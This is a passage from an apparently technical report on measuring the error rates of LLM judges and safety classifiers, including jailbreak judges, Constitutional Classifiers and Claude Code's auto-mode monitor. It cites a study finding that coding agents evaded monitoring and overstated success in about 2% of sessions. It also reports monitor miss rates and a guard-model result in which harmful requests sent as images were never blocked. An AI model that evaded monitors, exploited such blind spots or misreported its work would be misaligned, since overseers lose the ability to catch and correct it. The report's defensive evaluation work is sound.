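The average c fell from 0.55 under "answer first" prompts to 0.30 under "refuse first" prompts, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7% (calculated here). Clearer prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, without a significant change in d′.

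Telling a model to refuse made it refuse more, which isn't very surprising. More usefully, the study found that prompts barely improved the models' ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The same may well be true of a judge's grading instructions, but the study didn't test judges.

The measured d′ depends partly on how responses were classified. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every response other than a refusal as the opposite verdict, even an offer of a safe alternative or a clarifying question. Clarifying questions made up about a third of responses, and each one given in reply to a dangerous request counted as a miss. A small language model assigned the labels, and a human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with 69% of its labels on the full six-category scale. To limit cost, the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were tested on only 28 to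 30 requests each, so their d′ values aren't comparable with the others. The main pattern for prompts still held when the analysis used the same 28 requests for every model.

**Where the assumptions fail.** The study assumed equal spreads, which can't be checked from one pair of rates per condition. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, could check this because he had a continuous score for each case. He gave trivia questions to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. He treated correct answers as the signal, and the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as the evidence. Each threshold on this score gives one point on a plot of z(sensitivity) against z(false-positive rate). If the theory's simplest version holds, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1.

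The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. At the standard temperature setting it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, so the evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for wrong ones. When the spreads differ, d′ changes even if only the threshold moves. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and a judge catches 50% of violations at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, which gives a d′ of 2.0. If the judge lowers its threshold until it flags 16% of harmless cases, it catches 73% of violations, and d′ drops to 1.6 (calculated here). An auditor comparing these d′ values would wrongly conclude that the judge had become worse at telling the classes apart.

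A version of the theory with unequal spreads has its own measure, dₐ, but that version didn't fit the data well either. Cacioli reports a dₐ of 1.97 for Mistral-7B and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and concludes that Mistral discriminates better. But Llama has the higher AUC, at 0.77 compared with 0.71 for Mistral. If the evidence were normally distributed, a dₐ of 1.97 would imply an AUC of 0.92 (calculated here). Cacioli warns that Mistral's dₐ is sensitive to how one bins the scores. When the two measures disagree like this, the AUC is safer because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

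He had also registered a prediction that temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, would only shift the threshold, but it changed both parameters. From the lowest to the highest setting, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while the share of correct answers fell. Temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the cases differed between settings. Adding a request for caution to the system prompt didn't shift the threshold alone either. It moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered dₐ by 0.11 to 0.25, roughly the reverse of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals.

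All of this concerns ranking only, because signal detection theory ignores calibration, as Brown points out.

### Judges that err in opposite directions

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. The model got 4.7% of the 1,800 verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors raised the score. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

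Zhu needed trusted labels to find this. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient that uses only the verdicts, was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for a set of verdicts with no errors.

In safety evaluation, the lean of a judge can decide the result. Researchers who test a model's defenses usually report the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and a judge counts the successes. In June 2026, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four such judges on 596 responses, using the majority label of three people as the outcome. One was the classifier from HarmBench, trained for this task. The other three were small general models with a short grading prompt. The published rates imply 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses, and the following errors (all figures reconstructed or calculated here):

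| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 (2.6%) | 52 (16.0%) | 0.81 | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 (35.2%) | 41 (12.6%) | 0.52 | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 (82.6%) | 3 (0.9%) | 0.16 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 (94.1%) | 2 (0.6%) | 0.05 | 0.94 | 2.03 |

People judged 45% of the responses harmful. The classifier would label 53% harmful, Phi 36%, and the two Qwen models 8% and 3%. A defense could look nearly perfect merely because a Qwen model labeled the responses.

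Gao concludes that the two families fail in opposite ways, the trained classifier by flagging too much and the prompted models by missing too much. This describes the Qwen models well, but Phi's false-positive rate is close to the classifier's and its miss rate is more than ten times as high. Both of the classifier's likelihood ratios are better than Phi's, so on these data the classifier is sufficient for Phi, and no weighting of the two errors would justify choosing Phi. The Qwen models can't be ruled out, since their rare flags are stronger evidence of harm than the classifier's, though this comparison rests on only two or three false alarms.

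Phi and Qwen2.5-7B have very different J values (0.52 and 0.16) but almost the same d′. If the equal-spread model holds, Qwen's main problem is its threshold. Lowering it until Qwen flagged as many harmless responses as Phi would then raise Qwen's sensitivity from 17% to about 61%, close to Phi's 65%. With a slope of 0.6, which is in the range Cacioli found, sensitivity would rise to only 42% (both estimates calculated here). Gao's program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from each prompted model, so anyone with the labelled responses could check which estimate is closer by trying other thresholds.

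The comparison somewhat favors the classifier because HarmBench's developers built this set of responses to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the grading prompt, which instructed the models to be strict and to answer "Yes" only if the response actually provided harmful content. That wording may have caused some of the misses. The largest of the prompted models has about seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about judges built on frontier models.

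## Applying measured error rates to a new set of cases

Developers often audit a judge once and then keep using it on new models. Suppose a team has an audit set of 200 older responses. The judge then marks 1,000 responses from a new model, and the team wants to know what share of them are actually correct. The outcome is 1 if a response is correct, so sensitivity is measured on correct responses and specificity on wrong ones.

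The share of answers a judge passes can be far from the share that are correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a judge that passed 72% of a small model's answers to law questions, though only 33% were correct.

The old audit set can correct such a count only if some part of the joint distribution is the same for the new responses. Correction methods differ in which part they hold fixed, and they can give very different answers.

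### Five estimates from the same verdicts

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It holds p(f | x) fixed, so the judge keeps its sensitivity s and specificity t. If b is the true share of correct responses, the formula from the previous section gives the share q that the judge passes:

q = s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

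Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

b = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J.

Lee and colleagues compare this estimator with four others. To see how they differ, suppose 150 of the 200 audited responses were correct. The judge passed 135 of the 150 correct responses and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. It passes 60% of the new responses.

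| Estimator | Calculation | Estimate | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 | 0.50 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Naive | 0.60 | 0.60 | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error have to cancel out |
| Audit only | 0.75 | 0.75 | The share of correct responses |
| Difference | 0.60 + (0.75 − 0.75) | 0.60 | The gap between the true and the judged pass rate |
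| Conditional | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.66 | How often a response with each verdict is correct |

The difference estimator is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted labels. It adds the judge's average error in the audit set to the new count. In this audit set the judge failed 15 correct responses and passed 15 wrong ones, so its average error was zero and the estimator left the new count unchanged.

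The conditional estimator uses p(x | f). In the audit set, 135 of the 150 passed responses were correct (90%), and so were 15 of the 50 failed ones (30%). The estimator applies these two rates to the new verdicts.

Rogan–Gladen and the conditional estimator each imply a full table for the 1,000 new responses:

| | Sensitivity and specificity unchanged | Meaning of each verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|
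| Correct, passed | 450 | 540 |
| Wrong, passed | 150 | 60 |
| Correct, failed | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong, failed | 350 | 280 |
| Share correct | 50% | 66% |

The judge passes 600 responses and fails 400 in both columns, so choosing between the columns requires either labels on some of the new responses or knowledge of how the new set differs from the old one. More verdicts from the judge wouldn't help, even on a million more responses.

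The conditional estimator is exactly right in the second column, even though the share of correct responses has fallen from 75% to 66%. Lee and colleagues write that the audit-only, difference and conditional estimators all need this share to stay the same. That is true in the case they study, where sensitivity and specificity are fixed.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for verdicts with more than two categories, by inverting the whole table of error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and a judge that tended to give middle grades. The judge graded 312 papers "weak accept", when the true number was 250. The corrected count averaged 265. Each extra category adds more error rates to estimate, so rare categories may need merging first.

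### Which part stays fixed

We can turn the audited responses into either column of the table by discarding some of them. If we discard a random two thirds of the correct responses, the remaining set is half correct, and the judge passes 60% of it. The judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change, because its verdicts didn't affect which responses we discarded. If we instead discard a random half of the responses the judge passed, it again passes 60% of the remaining set, but 66% of that set is correct. The share of correct responses among those it passed, and among those it failed, doesn't change, because we ignored correctness when choosing what to discard.

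A new model that makes more mistakes of the same kind as the old one resembles the first case, which statisticians call label shift or base-rate shift. Filtering responses by the judge's verdict before sampling them resembles the second. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) treats a comparison of two models as label shift, under the explicit condition that the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. If the new model makes mistakes of a different kind, neither assumption holds.

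The two assumptions can't both hold when the share of correct responses changes, unless the judge is perfect. The judge in the example passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, so a pass triples the odds that a response is correct. Suppose those rates are the same for three models. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the odds go from 3 to 9, and 90% of its passed responses are correct. For a model that is right half the time, the odds go from 1 to 3, and 75% of its passed responses are correct. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, the figure is 50%.

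A change in precision is therefore weak evidence that a judge's behavior has changed. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the precision of one automatic scorer ranged from 79% to 97% across six conditions of the same study, with another language model's labels as the outcome. The scorer's error rates may have differed between conditions, or the property it flags may have been more common in some. The counts are also small, with 27 of 34 flags correct in the worst condition and 28 of 29 in the best.

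The conditional estimator is inaccurate when a model is much worse than the audited ones. If every response from a new model were wrong, the judge in the example would still pass 30% of them. The conditional estimate would then be 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 48%, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly give zero.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured this effect with real preference data, in which people had chosen between two chatbot answers. They varied the share of choices going to the first answer in the audit set and kept it at about 51% in the test set. Their method, which works like the conditional estimator but uses the judge's full score, was off by −0.14 when the audit share was 30% and by +0.14 when it was 70%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. This test favored Rogan–Gladen, because selecting cases by outcome leaves sensitivity and specificity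 unchanged. When the two sets matched, the typical error was 0.009 for their method and 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen.

### Confidence intervals for a corrected pass rate

A corrected pass rate is uncertain because the new set is a sample and because the error rates come from a limited audit. If there are n new responses, and the audit set has n₁ correct and n₀ wrong ones, the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

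[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − b)² × t(1 − t)/n₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/n₁] / J²

In the example, the three terms inside the brackets are 0.00024, 0.00105 and 0.00015. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.004, so the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 12 points (this and the example's other intervals were calculated for this report). Treating the verdicts as the truth would give an interval of 60% plus or minus 3 points, which doesn't contain 50%.

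Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, because the audit measured specificity on only 50 wrong responses. Letting the judge mark an unlimited number of new responses would narrow the interval only to plus or minus 11 points. Auditing 100 correct and 100 wrong responses instead of 150 and 50 would take the same number of labels and narrow it to plus or minus 10. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between correct and wrong responses, based on a small pilot audit. They also add a few imaginary cases to each count so that the interval works better in small samples.

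Auditors who want a particular mix should choose cases by their true class, for example from a collection with known answers. Choosing them by verdict would introduce the verification bias described earlier.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction by estimating the share of votes that each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and 10% of the votes served as the audit set in each of 100 random splits. The judge's raw counts were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

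Intervals this wide can make a ranking worse. The team also checked how often each method put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes in the audit set | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the models fairly well, and the correction mostly added noise until the audit set was larger. The correction can change the ranking only if the judge's error rates differ between models. If one pair of error rates is used for every model, a model with a higher judged pass rate always gets a corrected rate at least as high.

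**Correction or human labels alone.** A team with a fixed number of human labels could also skip the judge and have people label a sample of the new responses. In the example, 200 new labels would give an interval of plus or minus 7 points, narrower than the plus or minus 12 from correcting with the old audit set, but reusing the old labels adds no labeling cost.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming both options need the same number of labels and the judge's verdicts are free. If sensitivity equals specificity and half the responses are correct, Rogan–Gladen has the lower variance only if J exceeds about 0.71 (J² > 1/2). J must be higher when the true share of correct responses is further from one half.

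None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition when it was checked using the win rate of one model, Alpaca-13B. The stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Newer judges may do better on Chatbot Arena, but disagreement among voters limits how well any judge can do. If a single voter sides with the majority less than about 85% of the time, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice has a J below 0.71 (calculated here for evenly matched models).

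**Showing that a failure rate is below a limit.** Uncertainty in the judge's error rates also matters to a developer who wants to certify a model as safe. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses the judge flags, then subtract a margin for that uncertainty.

Judge A from the earlier sections flags 75.9% of violations and 14.5% of harmless responses. If the limit is 5% violations, Judge A would flag 17.6% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged responses and Judge A's audit of 1,000 cases, the margin is 2.0 points, so a model passes only if Judge A flags fewer than 15.6% of its responses, which corresponds to an estimated violation rate of 1.8%. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would therefore usually fail the test, although it meets the limit. If we knew Judge A's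 error rates exactly, an estimate just under 4.0% would be enough to pass (all calculated here with the formula of Feng and colleagues).

### When a judge treats two models differently

The intervals above assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new model. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter the model chose, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the audit set.

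On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for Qwen's answers and 0.094 for Gemma's. It passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it failed 40% of Qwen's wrong answers and 35% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact the better model, right on 76.6% of the test questions compared with Qwen's 71.8%. The estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
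|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw difference in verdicts had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With shared error rates, the correction divides the raw difference by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.382 is about −33. Dividing by J would be right if the judge had only shrunk a real difference, but this difference came mostly from the judge's harsher treatment of Gemma, and the correction magnified that too.

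The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every mismatch. If the judged pass rate is off by one point, the corrected rate is off by 2.6 points at a J of 0.382 and by 10.6 points at a J of 0.094. Using Gemma's own error rates removes the mismatch, but dividing by 0.094 makes the interval too wide to be useful.

The interval for a shared correction covers only sampling error, so it doesn't reflect this problem. In Fiedler's simulations, when a judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw verdicts.

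The biology questions are an extreme case. On math, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0, although the two models were practically tied.

The task may have made the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. They had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the audit scored them on whether the final answer letter was right. If a judge followed its instructions and failed a response that had bad reasoning but a lucky correct guess, the audit counted that as an error.

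A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge other models' answers on HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own provider. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

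### Labelling some of the new responses

If the team labels a random sample of the new responses, it no longer has to assume anything about the old ones. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, starts from the share of correct responses in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the verdicts:

estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (pass rate of the unlabelled responses − pass rate of the sample)

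If the judge passes more of the labeled sample than of the other responses, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest, and the formula lowers the estimate. Suppose the team labels 200 of the 1,000 new responses and finds 52% correct. The judge passes 64% of the sample and 59% of the other 800. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.59 − 0.64), or 49.5%.

With λ = 0 the formula ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ for yes-or-no verdicts. This value is the share of responses without labels, multiplied by the difference in p(x | f) between a pass and a fail. Suppose 80% of the new responses have no labels, half are correct, and the judge keeps its error rates. Then 75% of passed and 12.5% of failed responses are correct, so λ is 0.8 × 0.625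 = 0.5.

For the 200 labels and 800 further verdicts, the methods give these 95% intervals (calculated here from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues):

| Method | Plus or minus |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.6 points |
| Difference estimator | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 5.8 points |

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the share of correct responses directly. Here, that share among the labeled cases is the best evidence available, though it would be useless if the labels came from an old set with a different base rate. The difference estimator gives the judge's verdicts too much weight and is no better than the labels alone. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ can't do worse than the labels alone, because setting λ to zero gives the labels-only estimate.

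With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between verdicts and outcomes. At Judge A's original base rate this fraction is 18%, so its verdicts would help at most as much as having about 22% more labels (calculated here).

This gain is modest and can be even smaller. Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In some cases, the 90% intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals had close to the intended coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a simple interval from the labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide (calculated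 here), so these judges seem to have added nothing.

PPI++ did better than the alternatives in Fiedler's biology test, where it was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead. It still overstated the lead, and its intervals did not contain the true value, probably because of an unlucky choice of audit questions. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave nearly the same estimates with the same questions, and with a small J, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels. On the law questions, where the judge passed 72% of Gemma's answers, PPI++ estimated 37%, close to the true 33%.

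PPI++ needs labels on responses from each new model. If a team evaluates ten models with 200 labels each, it needs 2,000 labels, while a shared Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the original 200. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can't meet this requirement with another model's labels. Recovering a true difference between two models from their judged pass rates would require setting λ to 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.

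A single comparison between two models needs less labelling. In the biology test, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. Replacing the judge takes less labelling than replacing the model, because the team can run the new judge on responses that people have already labelled.

### Checks before reusing an audit set

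Error rates are specific to a model, prompt and threshold. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs all had accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%, but designs that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. Some models accepted every answer that nearly matched the reference, while others accepted none. If anything about the judge has changed, the auditor should run it on the labelled cases again.

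If the judge's sensitivity (s) and specificity (t) haven't changed, its pass rate on the new cases must lie between 1 − t and s, which is 30% to 90% in the example. A rate clearly outside this range means that at least one of them has changed, but a rate inside it doesn't show that they've stayed the same. Mistral Large passed 70% of Gemma's biology answers, well within the 60% to 99% range allowed by its error rates on Qwen's answers.

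Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new model and testing whether the corrected scores match the labels on average. They tried this on four variants of a chatbot, using a stronger model's grades as the outcome. Three variants passed, but the old calibration overstated the quality of the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own code were 0.065 too high after calibration.

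Passing such a test with few labels is weak evidence. In the example, the smallest error that 50 labels would have an 80% chance of detecting is 16 points, the gap between a true share of 50% and the conditional estimate of 66%. With 200 labels, it is about 8 points (both calculated here). Checking high and low scores separately can also reveal errors that cancel out in the average.

**Are the error rates the same for each model?** When a comparison uses the same error rates for both models, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. The models shouldn't share error rates if the interval for the difference excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them, as the math questions showed, particularly if the models are nearly tied.

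Other features of the responses may also affect the judge. For example, it may be more lenient with long answers, and the new model may write longer ones. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's result, and averaging the corrected results, weighted by the new model's shares of short and long answers. Each group needs enough labeled examples of both classes.

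If a check fails, the team can still report the raw verdicts without presenting them as a pass rate. If it has labelled a random sample of the new responses for these checks, it can also use those labels in PPI++ and leave the old audit set out of the estimate.

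## Auditing a safety classifier when harm is rare

In the audit of Judges A and B, 83 of the 1,000 responses were violations. A classifier that screens all of a chatbot's traffic may meet only one violation in every 1,000 messages. If the judges kept their sensitivity and false-positive rate, they would give these results on 100,000 such messages (calculated here):

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
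| Violations caught, out of 100 | 76 | 57 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 99,900 | 14,489 | 7,517 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Precision in the original audit | 32.1% | 40.5% |

A reviewer would read about 190 harmless messages for each violation that A catches, compared with about two in the original audit. The precision follows from Bayes' rule. With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity t,

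precision = s × b / [s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)]

When b is small, nearly all flags are false alarms, so precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the sensitivity. If A caught every violation, its precision would rise from 0.52% to only 0.69%, while halving its false-positive rate would double its precision. For half of A's flags to be correct, A could flag at most about one in 1,300 harmless messages.

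The base rate also changes how the judges compare. At one violation per 1,000, A still has the higher Youden's J but no longer has its narrow lead in resolution, which is 0.30% of the uncertainty term for A and 0.34% for B (calculated here). An auditor who ranks judges by resolution should therefore compute it at the base rate expected in use.

Small false-positive rates take a lot of data to measure. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a sensitivity of 90% and one violation per 1,000 messages, its precision could be anything from 23% to 100%. Unlabelled traffic also gives an upper bound, because when nearly all messages are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate. A classifier that flags 40 of 10,000 ordinary messages has a false-positive rate of at most about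 0.4%, apart from sampling error.

### What developers' figures leave out

Of the three free numbers in a two-by-two table, the figures that developers give for the classifiers below supply one or two.

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a language model generates from a written set of rules, or constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes more than one version. Attackers spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all forbidden questions, but this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which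 Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The 3,000-hour result and the 0.38-point rise therefore describe different classifiers.

The system refused over 95% of a set of new attacks with the improved version in place, compared with 14% for Claude without it. These rates measure sensitivity on attacks that the researchers built, so sensitivity on real misuse may differ.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a later system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. This gives only p(f), and completing the table requires two more numbers, such as the precision and the sensitivity. The flag rate does limit what those can be. If one query in 100,000 sought help with weapons, at most one flag in 50 could be correct. If one query in 1,000 did, the classifier could catch at most half of those queries.

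Reviewers could estimate the precision by labelling a random sample of the flags. The base rate then equals flag rate × precision / sensitivity. If a tenth of the flags were correct and the sensitivity were 95%, about one query in 19,000 would be harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that hired attackers found 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries. They counted an attack strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight test questions. One strategy did, and they divided that count by all 198,000 queries that the attackers sent, so the figure is not a miss rate.

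The two error rates are available for another Anthropic system, but the base rate is not. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, given to Claude after each response, to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The outcome here is the stronger classifier's verdict, so a mistake that both models make counts as correct.

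**Auto mode.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user before running a command. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. A fast first stage checks every action, and a slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags. A summary by gu-log (2026) gives these results:

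| Test set | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

*What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* (besthub.dev) reports that the 10,000 actions came from internal use. The 17% presumably means 9 misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30% (calculated here). No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over several runs or a copying error.

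Open-weight classifiers come with benchmark results, which also don't give the base rate of harm in deployment. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model (a language model trained as a safety classifier) that averages a 4.3% false-positive rate and a 9.5% miss rate across seven benchmarks. Its developers rechecked the failures and judged that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled test cases. They may be right, but rechecking only the failures can raise a classifier's score and cannot lower it.

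For each of these systems, Bayes' rule gives a precision at any base rate we care to assume (calculated here):

| Classifier | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B) | 90.5% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude's self-assessment | 78% | 1% | 44% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
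| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 68% | 17% | 2.0% |

The classifiers look for different things in different traffic, so the rows aren't a ranking. But in every row, precision depends at least as much on the unknown base rate as on the classifier.

The base rate also has to be measured in the same unit that the classifier judges. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success in about 2% of sessions each. These are misdeeds by agents rather than harmful requests by people, so they are closest to what auto mode is meant to detect. At a base rate of 2%, auto mode's precision would be 81%. But auto mode judges single actions. If each session has 100 actions, and each bad session has one bad action, the base rate per action is 0.02% and the precision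 is 4%. If the errors were independent, about a third of the harmless sessions would also contain at least one false alarm (all calculated here).

Acting on accounts instead of single conversations can compensate for low precision. Anthropic groups each day's self-assessment flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (凤凰网, 2026). Each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.78/0.01, or 78. For an account that starts at odds of 1 to 999, one flag raises the chance of harm to 7%, and two independent flags raise it to 86%.

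The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless user who sets off one false alarm tends to set off more like it. For example, a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day will be flagged many times.

### False alarms on different kinds of harmless text

A single false-positive rate is an average over all the harmless text in the test, weighted by how common each kind is. Sharma and colleagues measured the improved classifiers on several kinds:

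| Harmless text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without the classifiers |
| Chemistry-related questions from real users | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark | 26.05% |

If one conversation in 1,000 were as technical as the GPQA questions, those conversations would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five of them. The overall rate could therefore look excellent even if the classifier flagged a quarter of a research chemist's questions. Someone who asked ten such questions would have a 78% chance of at least two flags if the errors were independent (calculated here), so a rule based on repeated flags would pick out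 specialists.

Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers didn't understand the chemistry well enough. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of protection, which supports that explanation.

We can't tell from the later system's 0.05% flag rate whether the problem has gone away. The system's developers compared its components after setting each one's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. One component is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. Although the components refused the same share of ordinary chat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier models did.

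Resemblance to harmful text has an even larger effect in Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, an August 2026 study of three guard models. The guards judged 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones chosen because they look harmful, and 100 ordinary harmless ones. Each request arrived once as text and once as a picture of the same text:

| Guard | Sent as | Harmful, blocked | Harmless but suspicious, blocked | Ordinary harmless, blocked |
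|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
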